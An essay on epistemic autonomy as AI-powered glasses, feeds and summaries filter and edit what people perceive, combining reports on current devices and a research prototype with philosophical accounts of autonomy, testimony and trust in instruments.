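# Epistemic Autonomy When AI Filters and Edits What People Perceive

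## The ways AI selects, describes and alters what people perceive

A person has epistemic autonomy when they govern their own beliefs and attention, deciding, at least to a fair degree, what to look into and whom to believe. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, and they differ widely on how much independence from other people it takes.

Epistemic autonomy has a new application because AI software now filters or edits much of what people see, hear and read. It orders the posts in a social media feed, summarises a long message thread in two lines, and displays the translation of a street sign in a pair of glasses. AI-mediated perception means taking in one's surroundings through an AI system that selects, summarises, labels, alters or removes parts of them.

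Long before computers, editors chose the news and guidebooks influenced how tourists saw a town. But a guidebook is the same for every buyer, and tourists can put it away while they look at the sights. An AI system can produce a different result for each person and change it from moment to moment. Augmented reality (AR) adds computer-generated sights or sounds to the physical world as a person perceives it, so the result appears along with the street. An overlay is anything an AR device adds to the view, from a text label to a lifelike object.

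*Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expects wearable AI to eventually replace the smartphone as the main way people use technology. Meta sells these devices, so he has a financial interest in promoting that forecast. But the devices already exist, and phones routinely do some of the same things.

### Five operations

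Selection affects almost everyone online. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what a user sees. It typically gathers candidate posts, estimates how likely the user is to read or share each one, and puts the highest estimates at the top. Phones do something similar when they rank notifications. Smart glasses now present selected content too. Owners of Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses can browse Threads, the company's text-based social network, on a small display in the lens, or ask aloud for a coffee shop with good wifi and get a suggestion. Even if every post is genuine and the suggested shop is excellent, selection influences users through the order in which things appear and through what it leaves out.

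Summarising replaces the original words with new ones. Google's *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* (Izadi, 2026) lists summaries of missed messages among the functions of the company's new audio glasses, which connect to the AI model Gemini and speak into the wearer's ear. Samsung (2026), Google's hardware partner, promises the same for long messages. A summary can omit an important detail, such as that the meeting has moved to the back entrance, or add something the sender never wrote. The original is still on the phone, but people use summaries so that they don't have to open it.

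Labelling adds a description to something that stays in view. Google's examples include naming a cloud formation and explaining a confusing parking sign. A wearer can also look at a foreign menu and hear it translated. A person who knows clouds can check the label against the cloud, but the people who most need a translation are the least able to check it.

Altering means changing how something looks or sounds, as the familiar face filters in video apps do. Speech translation on Google's glasses is a subtler example. According to Izadi, it matches the speaker's tone and pitch. The wearer therefore hears words the speaker never said, in a voice like the speaker's. If the software turns a polite refusal into a curt one, the speaker will seem curt.

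Removal, which researchers call diminished reality, hides or replaces a real thing in a person's view. An everyday equivalent for sound is noise-cancelling earbuds, which pick up outside sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy of the sound wave, so that the two largely cancel out in the ear. Ad blockers remove advertisements from web pages, but Google, Samsung and Meta list no feature for their glasses that would hide a billboard in the street.

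In practice, these operations overlap. A summary selects as well as describes, and blurring a crowd both alters the view and removes people from it. The distinctions still matter because each operation leaves people with different ways to catch a mistake. They can compare a wrong label with the thing it describes, and a post that the feed skipped is usually still on the site, where they can find it. When something has been cleanly edited out of their view, nothing prompts them to check.

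### What is on sale and what exists only in the laboratory

Meta began selling the Ray-Ban Display glasses in US shops on 30 September 2025, from $799. The price includes a wristband that reads electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, so small hand movements control the display. Meta says the glasses now offer live translation in 20 languages, walking directions in every US city, the Threads feed and Instagram videos. Their AI assistant answers questions about what the wearer is looking at, such as whether a food is a good source of fibre. Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta Ray-Ban Display getting feature updates including holographic avatar support* that the glasses would reach five new markets in autumn 2026.

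It is unclear how much people use the glasses in a typical day. In *I've used Meta Ray-Ban Display for a year, and I like them*, Sutrich (2026) found "not enough to do with them yet". This is one reviewer's opinion, but it helps balance the claims made in a keynote speech.

The Google and Samsung glasses go on sale in the United States and South Korea on 10 December 2026, from $395, according to Gizchina's *Samsung Gemini Glasses Ship Dec 10 From $395* (2026). These first models have a camera and speakers but no display, so Samsung's announcement overstates what they do when it describes bringing AI "into the user's line of sight". Google plans to release glasses with a display later.

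These announcements are good evidence of what the products are meant to do, but not of how well they do it. Neither Izadi's May announcement nor Samsung's in July gives an error rate for translations or summaries, though Samsung notes in the small print that translation and navigation may vary by language, region and network.

Technology that alters sound is further along than technology that alters sight. Besides cancelling noise, many earbuds have a transparency mode, which picks up surrounding sound with microphones and plays a processed version to the wearer. Some glasses now process sound too. CGMagazine's *Meta Connect 2025 Showcases Three New AI Glasses Built for Everyday Use* describes conversation focus, a function that amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is talking to.

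Display glasses like Meta's are worse at removing things from view than at adding them because their lenses are transparent. They use a waveguide, a thin layer that carries light from a tiny projector to the eye, so they can only add light to the scene. A bright label can cover part of a poster, but the glasses cannot remove the poster. A passthrough headset covers the eyes, films the surroundings and shows the wearer the video on internal screens, so software can change the wearer's view in any way it can change live video. Consumers can already buy passthrough headsets, such as Meta's Quest 3 and Samsung's Galaxy XR, but few people would walk through a town in one. The hardware is shrinking, however. Horaczek (2026), in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*, reports that Meta plans to sell a headset of about 100 grams in 2027, with the processor and battery in a separate unit that clips to a pocket.

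*ShadAR* (Mei, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that gives an idea of what such hardware would allow. It connects a Quest 3 headset to a desktop computer and changes the wearer's view on a spoken request. The wearer presses a button and says, for instance, "Blur all people." Software transcribes the request and sends it, with one frame of the current view, to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, which writes a shader, a short program that computes the colour of each pixel. Meanwhile, an object detector on the desktop outlines the people, books or bottles in the video, and the headset applies the shader only to pixels inside the relevant outlines.

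In a test with 30 requests, the new view appeared about 33 seconds after the wearer stopped speaking when the language model reasoned briefly, and about 43 seconds after when it reasoned for longer. With brief reasoning, 26 of the 30 shaders had correct syntax at the first attempt, compared with 28 with longer reasoning. A shader with correct syntax can still blur the wrong thing. Once running, the effect refreshed about 45 times a second.

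Mei and colleagues also invited 21 researchers in human-computer interaction to try the system, and noticed that they phrased requests in two ways. Some specified the edit ("Pixelate everything except my screen"). Others named a goal ("Make me laugh") and let the language model choose how to achieve it. The difference matters for autonomy. In the paper's illustration, an office worker called Anne asks the system to blur everything except her monitor, then to exempt her water bottle so that she doesn't forget to drink. She can correct the system because she gave the instruction and can see the blur. If she had asked only for help concentrating, the software would have chosen what to hide, and if it had used a less obvious effect than a blur, she might not have noticed that the bottle was missing.

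Conventional AR systems keep track of virtual objects and draw them over the camera image. *Generative Augmented Reality* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a single video model that generates each entire frame from the previous frames, sensor readings, the wearer's movements and an instruction. There would be no separate overlay to switch off, because even an unchanged shopfront would be the model's rendering. The paper surveys techniques and sets out a research programme, and does not describe an existing product.

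### A visitor in an unfamiliar town

A visitor to an unfamiliar town, in a country whose language she cannot read, might wear glasses that translate signs, hide advertisements, mark each shop as open or closed, and summarise her messages. This example combines features at different stages of development. Translation is on sale now, and message summaries are days away. Marking shops would take little more than a display and a directory of opening hours. Hiding advertisements has only been done in the laboratory.

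She sees the word "open" floating over a bakery and comes to believe that the bakery is open. To believe something is to take it to be true, even without putting it into words or thinking about it. Her belief is justified if she has good enough grounds for it, even if it is false. For example, the label may have been right all week, but the bakery closed ten minutes ago when the baker went home ill. If she had only guessed that the bakery was open and was right, her belief would be true but unjustified.

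Suppose she asks a passer-by instead, who tells her that the bakery closes at six. Philosophers call this testimony, which means learning something by being told it. Much of what anyone knows comes this way. It is disputed whether a mark in a pair of glasses also counts as testimony or is more like a thermometer reading, and the answer affects what she needs before she may believe it.

Either way, much depends on reliability, meaning how often a source is right about the kind of question at hand, in the conditions at hand. The conditions are easy to forget. Her glasses might be right about 95% of shops on an ordinary Tuesday but only about half on a public holiday, so she can't use the Tuesday figure to decide how much to trust them on the holiday.

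She gets closer and sees dark windows and chairs stacked on the tables. This is a defeater, which is information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. She was reasonable to believe the mark until she saw the chairs, but she no longer is unless she learns something that explains them. If she waits at the door because the glasses still show "open", that is overreliance, which means following a system's output when it is wrong and the person could have noticed. If the windows had been lit and the chairs in place, she would have been misled without relying too much on the glasses.

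Removing things from view complicates this. Suppose the baker has taped a handwritten notice to the door, "closed for a family funeral", and the software misclassifies it as an advertisement and hides it. A defeater for the visitor's false belief was there in the street, but she did not ignore it, because the same device that gave her the belief also hid the notice from her.

Justified trust is reliance on a source that a person can reasonably believe, given the source's reliability and the signs of error available to that person. Even if the visitor's trust is justified, she may lack autonomy, because she may not govern her own beliefs.

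Suppose the marks are nearly always right and she has good reason to think so, but the maker, without telling her, leaves out every shop that pays it no commission. Her beliefs about the shops she notices are well founded, but the maker has largely determined which shops she thinks about at all. Now suppose she chose every filter herself, knows exactly what each one hides, and still believes the "open" marks after finding three marked shops locked in a row. She has about as much control as a person can have, but her belief is unjustified. How far the first case counts as a loss of autonomy depends on which account of autonomy is right.

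### What the evidence can establish

Philosophical argument can show that these questions can have different answers, as the bakery cases do, and can clarify what a given view of trust or autonomy implies. But finding out how often real people end up in the visitor's position requires empirical research.

Laboratory experiments are the best way to establish cause. Researchers randomly assign people to see an overlay or no overlay, a correct summary or a faulty one, and compare what they then believe or do. The experimenter knows the right answer, so errors are easy to count. But the conditions are artificial. Sessions are short, the device is often new to participants, and their mistakes have little consequence. Someone who accepts a false label in a twenty-minute task might learn to distrust it within a week, or might stop paying attention altogether.

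Field experiments on feeds randomly assign real users to see different content in their everyday feeds for weeks or months, then measure their opinions or behaviour. They can detect effects that build up slowly, or show that a feared effect is small over that period. They provide weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once, because the participants' friends and the people who write the posts carry on as before. They also test only how content is selected, so a finding about reordered posts does not automatically apply to altered views of a street.

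Studies of systems in use, based on interviews, diaries or checks of real outputs, show which errors occur outside the laboratory and how people cope with them. They rarely isolate a cause, partly because people who choose to wear AI glasses differ from people who do not. Users also cannot report mistakes they never noticed, which is a serious gap when studying omissions and removals.

Trials of safeguards compare people who get a safeguard, such as a warning or a link to the original source, with people who do not. A good result shows that the safeguard helped with the errors in the trial, but not whether users will still read the warning after seeing it many times.

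All the empirical designs measure accuracy more easily than governance. Researchers can compare a participant's answer with the correct one, but they have no similar standard for whether a belief is the participant's own. Studies therefore use proxies, such as how often people open the source or overrule the system, and the right proxies depend on what one thinks autonomy requires.

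## What epistemic autonomy requires

### Working everything out alone

One long-standing view is that people govern their beliefs by working things out for themselves. René Descartes wrote in 1628 that inquirers should not rely on other people's ideas. John Locke held in 1689 that another person's opinion does not give us knowledge even when it is true. In 1784 Immanuel Kant called people immature if they cannot use their own understanding without someone else's guidance, and urged his readers to find the courage to use theirs. The advice is still popular. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection of essays on epistemic autonomy, Matheson and Lougheed mention an open letter in which nearly 30 scholars from Princeton, Harvard and Yale urged new students to think for themselves.

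In *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006), Elizabeth Fricker considered a person who took nobody's word for anything. This person would have to give up most of history, science and geography, along with her own date of birth. Matheson and Lougheed quote Fricker's verdict that she would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". She might suspect everyone of lying, be unable to grasp that other people know things she doesn't, or see that her doctor knows more about her illness than she does and still not believe the doctor. John Hardwig had reached a similar conclusion in 1985, writing that his beliefs would be crude and untested if he pursued this kind of autonomy across the board.

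A self-reliant visitor to the unfamiliar town would have to switch off her glasses. She also could not use a phrasebook or rely on the opening hours that the baker posted, so she could find out whether the bakery was open only by looking through the windows and trying the door. By this standard, a printed map threatens her autonomy in the same way as the glasses do, so the ideal of self-reliance does not help her decide which kinds of help to accept.

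### Managing one's own inquiries

In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson separates autonomy from independence. He describes two people who think badly. The Maverick insists on figuring everything out himself, so he knows very little and holds many mistaken beliefs that a friend could have corrected. The Codependent leaves nearly every question to someone else, including whom to ask. The person who manages their intellectual life well falls between the two.

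Matheson defines an epistemically autonomous person as someone who judges well when and how to rely on their own thinking, and when and how to rely on other people's. They conduct their inquiries in line with those judgements because they care about the truth. Someone who works alone out of pride, or defers out of cowardice, lacks the virtue even if they get the right answer.

The definition concerns inquiry because people have little direct control over their beliefs. Nobody can believe that a bakery is open just by deciding to. Matheson compares believing with getting a job. Sam can autonomously apply for a job, but whether he gets it is not up to him. Similarly, people can choose what to look into, how to look into it and how much of the work to do themselves, and their beliefs result from that inquiry.

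Matheson also requires the judgements to be good ones, so trying hard is not enough. Being happy with one's sources is not enough either. He borrows an example from the philosopher Marina Oshana, in which a woman named Harriet prefers to be subservient to her husband, but only because the people around her have taught her that she is inferior to him. She has made these principles her own, but she is still not autonomous. The case of a visitor who has grown fond of her glasses is much milder, but her fondness is equally poor evidence that she is autonomous.

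Matheson gives reasons both for deferring to others and for thinking for oneself. Other people often know the answer already or have better evidence, and refusing to believe a credible speaker without good reason can wrong them. But experts owe the community their independent judgement, and understanding requires people to see for themselves how the evidence supports a conclusion. The visitor cannot learn the language in a weekend, so she has good reason to defer about the menu. But she needs more than a row of "closed" marks to understand why the whole street shuts at two o'clock.

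This virtue is different from freedom from interference in one's inquiries, which Matheson notes is also called epistemic autonomy. The visitor whose glasses leave out every shop that pays the maker no commission lacks that freedom, because the maker is interfering with her search without her knowledge. Yet nothing is wrong with her intellectual character, and her judgement about when to rely on the glasses may be as good as anyone's could be, given what the maker has told her. Finding that users have excellent intellectual habits would therefore not show that they are autonomous in both senses.

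### Replacing autonomy with interdependence

If the autonomous person spends most of their time relying on others, "autonomy" may be a bad name for what they do well. Levy (2023) argues this in *Against Intellectual Autonomy* by imagining a planet just like Earth, except that its philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down". When challenged, they explain that the virtue means shouting down the right people at the right time, and that it usually calls for listening respectfully. They judge particular cases as we do, but Levy thinks the name would still do harm, because people who learned it would be quicker to notice chances to silence someone than chances to listen.

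He thinks the term "intellectual autonomy" does similar damage. Philosophers begin almost every account of it by explaining that it doesn't mean what it sounds like. When people on social media tell each other to "do your own research", philosophers who defend a virtue called "intellectual autonomy" are in a weak position to object.

Levy's replacement is intellectual interdependence, a disposition to think with other people and consult them. He takes the term from the philosopher Heather Battaly, who treats it as a second virtue alongside autonomy. One of her examples is a person who makes up her own mind that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Battaly thinks this person has too much autonomy but does not lack interdependence, because there is no one reliable to defer to on this question. Levy replies that a layperson could find out that the question is unsettled only by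 listening to experts, so her mistake was failing to consult them.

People who rely on one another for knowledge can still be selective about what they believe. On Levy's account, those who defer well consider whether the speaker seems competent and shares their values, whether others agree, and whether the claim is plausible. He concedes that people who see themselves as thinking with others might be too easily intimidated and keep quiet about something the group needs to know. He answers that institutions such as peer review can make room for dissent, and that well-channelled dissent is itself a way of thinking with others.

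Matheson and Levy would give the visitor nearly the same advice and differ mostly in emphasis. Levy's version is more useful for judging her glasses because it draws attention to the signs people need to defer well. If a passer-by tells her that the bakery is open, she can see whether he is carrying bread, and she can ask somebody else. The word "open" displayed in a lens gives her far fewer signs to judge by. And if one company's software produces the marks, the reviews and the directions, their agreement is not the kind of consensus that should reassure her.

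### TrueTemp and the history of a belief

Matheson and Levy are concerned with how people conduct their inquiries, while the philosopher J. Adam Carter is concerned with individual beliefs. In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, Carter (2020) argues that a person can know something only if their belief in it is autonomous. He starts from a thought experiment that Keith Lehrer published in 1990.

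A surgeon implants a tiny device in the head of a man called TrueTemp, who doesn't know it is there. The device measures the temperature at his scalp and causes him to have an accurate thought about it. He accepts these thoughts without reflection, never checks a thermometer and is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much. One day he correctly believes that it is 104 degrees. Most philosophers who study knowledge deny that he knows this, even though the process that produced his belief is very reliable.

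Lehrer and William Alston disagree about why TrueTemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer thinks he lacks a further belief, that the process giving him these thoughts is reliable. Alston thinks he lacks a good reason for his temperature belief. Carter responds by imagining an upgraded device that also makes TrueTemp believe a suitable reason and base his temperature belief on it. TrueTemp now has what Lehrer and Alston asked for, but Carter thinks he is no closer to knowing, because the reason got into his head in the same way as the belief it supports.

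John Greco and Duncan Pritchard offer another explanation, that knowledge has to come from a person's own cognitive abilities, which must be integrated with the rest of the person's mind. If TrueTemp's temperature beliefs were integrated, shivering might make him doubt that it was 104 degrees.

In Carter's hardest version, the device also rewires TrueTemp's mind so that his temperature beliefs do respond to his other ways of forming and evaluating beliefs. Carter's later book, *Autonomous Knowledge*, as quoted in Sylvan's *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, makes explicit that the beliefs respond only because the device controls those other dispositions as well. If TrueTemp shivers and reconsiders, for example, the device also controls how he reconsiders.

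Carter suspects that this series has no end. Whatever condition philosophers propose about evidence, reliability or ability, someone can imagine a device that makes TrueTemp meet it, and he still won't know the temperature. Carter concludes that knowledge also requires the belief to be autonomous. He acknowledges that philosophers could instead look for a condition that no device can satisfy for TrueTemp, or accept that TrueTemp does know the temperature.

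Carter argues that consent matters to moral responsibility but not to knowledge, so TrueTemp's consent would not solve the problem. You are responsible for a crash if you chose to take hallucinogenic drugs before driving, but not if someone forced you to take them and put you behind the wheel. But TrueTemp is no closer to knowing the temperature if he paid the surgeon. Carter adds in a footnote that it could make a difference if TrueTemp had also learned how the device works. By the same reasoning, a customer who clicks "agree" when she sets up her glasses has not done much for the autonomy of her later beliefs, though learning how the filters work may do more.

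Carter holds that a belief's autonomy depends on more than the present state of a person's mind. He imagines Ann and Beth, whose minds are identical. Both believe that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro. Ann read it in a book, but scientists brainwashed Beth into believing it because they wanted her to match Ann. Carter allows that the two women may be equally justified, since the same mental states support their belief, but he holds that only Ann knows it. Because their minds are now the same, the difference must lie in how each came to have the belief.

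Carter also considers a test, adapted from the philosopher John Christman, of whether the person would feel alienated from the belief on learning where it came from. He thinks this depends too much on temperament. Someone mistreated by a meteorologist in childhood might recoil from a good weather report, while a cyborg enthusiast might be delighted to hear about his implant. Neither reaction affects whether the person knows the temperature.

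Under Carter's final condition, a belief lacks autonomy if and only if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted their cognitive competences and, as a result, cannot easily enough give it up. A belief that someone formed through their own competences therefore counts as autonomous even if they cannot easily give it up, and so does an implanted belief that they could easily drop.

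Each phrase handles a particular case. "Pre-empted" covers a device that surgeons fit in infancy, before the child has any competences to bypass. Carter uses "competence" to mean an ability to get things right when one is in good shape and suitably placed. That definition handles the case of a TrueTemp who chooses his future beliefs while very drunk, or by flipping a coin in a room without books or a computer. "Easily enough" covers a belief that only a freak bolt of lightning could dislodge.

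The visitor's belief that the bakery is open clearly meets Carter's condition, because she read the mark herself and will give up the belief when she sees chairs stacked on the tables. The case is harder to classify when the software hides the baker's notice about the funeral. She is then a little like TrueTemp in the empty room, with her competences intact but without the information they need. Yet she would change her mind at once if the information reached her. Carter designed his condition for devices that compel belief, and it is unclear how it applies to devices that only withhold reasons for doubt.

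The critics mostly doubt that Carter needs an extra condition. Sylvan argues that it follows from Ernest Sosa's earlier condition that a person knows something only if the accuracy of their belief manifests their competence. If the implant bypasses TrueTemp's competences, the accuracy of his belief cannot manifest them, so he fails Sosa's test. A more sophisticated implant would not help him pass, because a belief cannot both result from compulsion and manifest the believer's own competence.

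Sylvan is also unconvinced by the twins example. If Beth's mind is just like Ann's, Beth now holds her belief through the same rational capacities, and she may know that the scribe was called Tiro, however strangely she came to believe it. Sylvan compares her to a loyal North Korean who trusts state television out of patriotism but can still learn the local weather from it.

In *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of Carter's book, Tweedt (2022) suggests that TrueTemp may know the temperature in the later versions. Someone with an artificial heart still counts as pumping blood, so perhaps someone with a well-integrated artificial faculty still counts as knowing. Tweedt also objects to the part of Carter's condition about giving up a belief. A device could rewire TrueTemp's entire mind and leave him ready to drop his temperature beliefs when he met good evidence against them. Those beliefs would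 be autonomous by Carter's definition, but Carter says they are not. Tweedt would judge whether a belief is autonomous by its history alone.

Another of Tweedt's objections is more relevant to wearable devices. Carter allows that people can gain real know-how through an implant once they have had time to calibrate it and learn when it misfires. Tweedt replies that this makes autonomy hard to distinguish from skill, and that the same allowance should then apply to TrueTemp's beliefs. Sylvan and Tweedt together make it doubtful that autonomy is a separate ingredient of knowledge, but the allowance for practice is plausible either way. A visitor who has spent a month learning that the marks go wrong on public holidays is using her own competence when she believes them on an ordinary day. This doesn't settle whether the glasses could by then be part of her mind.

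### Autonomy in degrees

If practice can make a borrowed belief more a person's own, autonomy probably comes in degrees. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) propose four typical features of autonomy, each of which a person can have to some degree: figuring things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's cognitive competences, and believing conscientiously. Self-reliance is one of these features, but it does not determine by itself whether a person is autonomous.

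Their example is Grammarly, software that corrects people's writing. A nine-year-old has minimal autonomy when using it, while a professional editor keeps a high degree of autonomy because she is competent to recognise a bad suggestion. So whether a translation tool preserves autonomy also depends on who is using it.

Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent. Suppose the visitor half remembers the local language from school. After a week with the glasses, she may feel that her reading has come back, when she has only been reading the translation. She could find out by trying to read without the glasses for an hour.

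Grading makes some comparisons difficult. A visitor who has excellent reasons to trust her glasses but cannot read the signs does well on one feature and badly on another, and it isn't obvious how to weigh one against the other. Still, grading seems closer to the truth than a single pass-or-fail test.

In their book *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy (2026) hold that epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology. They call independence a myth in the subtitle. The book keeps the word "autonomy", which Levy had wanted to replace three years earlier.

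The two philosophers also lead a research project at Oxford and Glasgow on how far autonomy is scaffolded. Autonomy is scaffolded when people need outside supports, such as information, cognitive tools and other people, to develop and exercise it (Uehiro Oxford Institute, *Epistemic Autonomy*). *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) extends the idea to AI by considering large language models as scaffolding for patients deciding whether to consent to a treatment.

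Dependence alone cannot be enough for autonomy, or the Codependent would be a model of it. Carter, Levy and their colleagues therefore ask when scaffolding stops supporting people's agency and becomes paternalistic. They suggest that deferring to others about facts is much less problematic than deferring about values. An AI that translates a street sign for a visitor helps with a question she already has, but if it also displays a "worth a visit" badge, it is advising her on how to spend her afternoon, and she may not notice that she never asked for that advice.

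### How true labels can take over attention

Glasses that label only the shops paying a commission can also give the visitor a false picture of the town as a whole, even if every label is accurate. Suppose 11 of the town's 40 shops belong to chains. Ten shops pay the maker of the glasses a commission, and eight of those ten are chains. Going by the labels, the visitor would conclude that four in five shops belong to chains, when the real figure is just over one in four.

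She can avoid this mistake by remembering that the labelled shops are only a sample, but remembering this won't lead her into the second-hand bookshop. Her attention is limited, and a bright label on a café takes some that might have gone to the unlabelled door beside it. What she notices affects what she wonders about, which affects what she looks into and therefore what she believes. If Matheson is right that people control their inquiries much better than their beliefs, then steering her attention interferes with her where she would otherwise have had the most control.

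In *Autonomy of attention*, Kärki distinguishes two things a distracted person might lack. A person has agency of attention when she decides what to attend to now, rather than reacting automatically. She has autonomy of attention only if her second-order desires, which are desires about her own desires, effectively influence those decisions. Suppose the visitor decides to read each message summary as it arrives, but wishes she were less interested in them. If that wish doesn't affect what she does, she has agency of attention without autonomy.

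The visitor may have a strong second-order desire to be curious about small local shops, and may act on it whenever she sees one labelled. But she cannot correct for the bias introduced by the hidden commission, because she does not know about it.

Selection does not always have this effect. If the visitor asks the glasses to hide advertisements so that she can look at the buildings, the filter carries out her own wishes, and she may govern her attention better with it than without it. Matheson and Lougheed discuss an intermediate case, in which a juror called Sally never sees some of the evidence because the judge has ruled that it would probably mislead her. This may make her more likely to reach the right verdict, but she loses some autonomy because other people choose her evidence without giving her a say. The rules of evidence are at least public, and lawyers for both sides can argue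 over how the judge applies them, whereas nobody can argue on the visitor's behalf about a commission that the maker keeps secret.

### A justified belief without autonomy, and the reverse

Suppose a visitor who needs a pharmacy is wearing the commission-driven glasses, which mark one on the main square as open. Her belief that it is open is true. It is also justified, because the marks have been right about every shop she has tried for two weeks and she has no reason to doubt this one. But the glasses have left out two nearer pharmacies that pay no commission, so she is considering the one on the square because the maker arranged for her to.

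Carter's condition would not count the pharmacy case as a failure of autonomy, since the visitor formed her belief by reading a label and could easily give it up. His own example of a justified belief without autonomy, Beth's belief about Cicero's scribe, is vulnerable to Sylvan's reply that Beth may know the scribe's name after all. A similar reply would not work against the pharmacy case, which doesn't depend on a defect in the belief. The visitor lacks control over her search whether or not she knows the pharmacy is open.

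The other visitor has put her glasses away because she wants to find out for herself. She sees a pharmacy with its shutters half down and concludes that it is closed, even though a customer is walking out with a paper bag and she has just passed several open shops with their shutters half down against the sun. Nobody has hidden anything from her or pushed her towards this conclusion. She chose the question and the method, and she would change her mind if she tried the door. The belief is her own, but it is unjustified because she has ignored evidence in plain view.

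Matheson would call her a Maverick, someone who has too much of the trait of autonomy and therefore lacks the virtue. Requiring good judgement for autonomy brings it closer to justification, but an autonomous belief can still be unjustified. A person with excellent intellectual habits is sometimes careless, and the conclusions she reaches then are still her own.

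## When it is reasonable to believe what a device shows or says

After two weeks of accurate marks from her glasses, the visitor has good reason to believe that the pharmacy on the square is open. She had no such record on her first morning in the town, so whether she could reasonably have believed the glasses that morning depends on what anyone needs before believing a source. Philosophers have mostly discussed that question with human speakers in mind.

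### Trusting people with and without reasons

Reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume in the 1740s, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and the hearer must have no unanswered reason to doubt what the speaker says. Suppose a passer-by tells the visitor that the bakery is open. She hears him, remembers that people who answered such questions were usually right, and infers that he probably is too. On this view, the justification for believing testimony reduces to that provided by perception, memory and inference.

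Global reductionists ask for reasons to think that people in general tell the truth. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect enough such reasons. To check Alice's report, a person might need Bill's, and to check Bill's, she might need Carly's, so she either argues in a circle or never finishes.

Elizabeth Fricker defends a local version of reductionism, which asks only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) argued that hearers can independently confirm that a speaker is trustworthy. She rejected the arguments that hearers have a right to assume this without evidence unless special circumstances count against it. Reductionists worry that such a right would let people believe an anonymous blogger just because they had no reason to doubt him.

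Non-reductionists accept the presumptive right. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid thought people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of when to be suspicious. Later defenders include Coady and Tyler Burge. In one of their best cases, which resembles the visitor's, a traveller who has just arrived in a new country asks a stranger for directions, and he says the hotel is three blocks away. She seems justified in believing him, although she knows almost nothing about him or how honest people are in that town. Some reductionists reply that the context gives her evidence, since strangers have little reason to lie about where a hotel is.

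Michaelian (2010) used psychological research on lie detection to argue against Fricker in *In defence of gullibility*. This research suggests that people who monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness do about as well as people who trust blindly. That weakens the case for watching a speaker's manner, but it has less force against other kinds of positive reasons, such as a long record of correct answers.

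The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a case that poses a problem for non-reductionists. Some aliens drop a notebook in which they have written, in what looks like English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The person who reads it has no reason to doubt the report, but she also has no reason to believe it, because she doesn't know whether aliens keep honest diaries or what their words mean.

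A new pair of AI glasses falls between the stranger and the notebook. Reid's argument doesn't apply to the glasses, because the software's reliability depends on how a company built and trained it, which varies from product to product. But the visitor knows more than the reader of the notebook, because she has used maps and translation apps on her phone and they mostly worked. A local reductionist would let her count that experience as evidence, but not the maker's advertised accuracy, which is further testimony, and from an interested party.

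It therefore seems fairer to require positive reasons for trusting a device than for trusting a stranger. This requirement is also easier to meet in one respect, since the glasses produce the same kind of claim hundreds of times and she can test some of them. However, she has to test each kind separately. Fricker objected to global reductionism partly because people are far more reliable on some topics than on others, and the same is true of a device that translates menus, names clouds and reports opening hours. The device uses the same voice for all of these, so its tone doesn't show her which claims are less reliable, whereas a passer-by who doesn't know the town will often admit it.

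Some non-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, add that hearers must stay alert for reasons to doubt what they are told. On this view, the visitor may believe the mark over the bakery by default only if she would notice evidence against it, such as the stacked chairs.

### Seen, read off or told

When a visitor's glasses display the word "open" over a bakery, she reads that it is open rather than seeing it for herself, as she would if the door were ajar and people were queuing inside. So the trust that people ordinarily place in their eyes doesn't automatically extend to the label. But if the glasses hide a notice on the bakery's door, she seems to see a bare door, and she believes there is no notice because she trusts her eyes.

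A label could instead be like a thermometer reading. Ernest Sosa, whose account of knowledge Sylvan used against Carter, argues that instruments and testimony justify beliefs in a similar way, because both depend on reliability. If he is right, the visitor needn't decide whether her glasses are more like a thermometer or a passer-by. One objection is that some attitudes make sense towards a speaker but not towards an instrument. She can reasonably resent a man who lied to her about the way to the station, but not a faulty compass. If she is entitled to believe a speaker partly because he is responsible for his words, reliability doesn't fully explain why testimony justifies belief.

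Goldberg also links testimony to reliability, but he holds that the reliability of a hearer's belief depends partly on the mental processes that produced the speaker's statement. If the passer-by has confused two bakeries, the visitor's belief is badly formed even though she heard him perfectly. Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* describes this claim, the extendedness hypothesis, as the central one in Goldberg's book. Goldberg (2024) argues in *Testimonial Reliance* that most theories miss something about a hearer's dependence on the speaker because they locate justification in the individual hearer.

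A thermometer has no mental processes to include, and it is controversial whether an AI model has any. Even so, the visitor's belief depends on steps she cannot inspect. Somebody entered the bakery's hours in a directory, software matched the shopfront to the entry, and a model may have reworded the result. If any step went wrong, she couldn't tell from the word she sees.

People usually learn how far to trust instruments by using them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a washing machine that consistently underestimates how long it will take. Its owner can compare the prediction with the actual time and adjust. The paper contrasts this with a chatbot, whose accuracy varies with the query and whose fluent language seems to encourage people to rely on the text instead of checking it. It cites a finding that fewer than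 1% of people shown Google's AI summaries click a link to verify them.

AI glasses produce both kinds of output. The visitor can test an "open" mark by trying the door, much as the washing machine's owner can look at the clock. She can't test a menu translation that way, because if a dish surprises her, the translation may have been wrong, the kitchen may have made a mistake, or the local recipe may be unusual.

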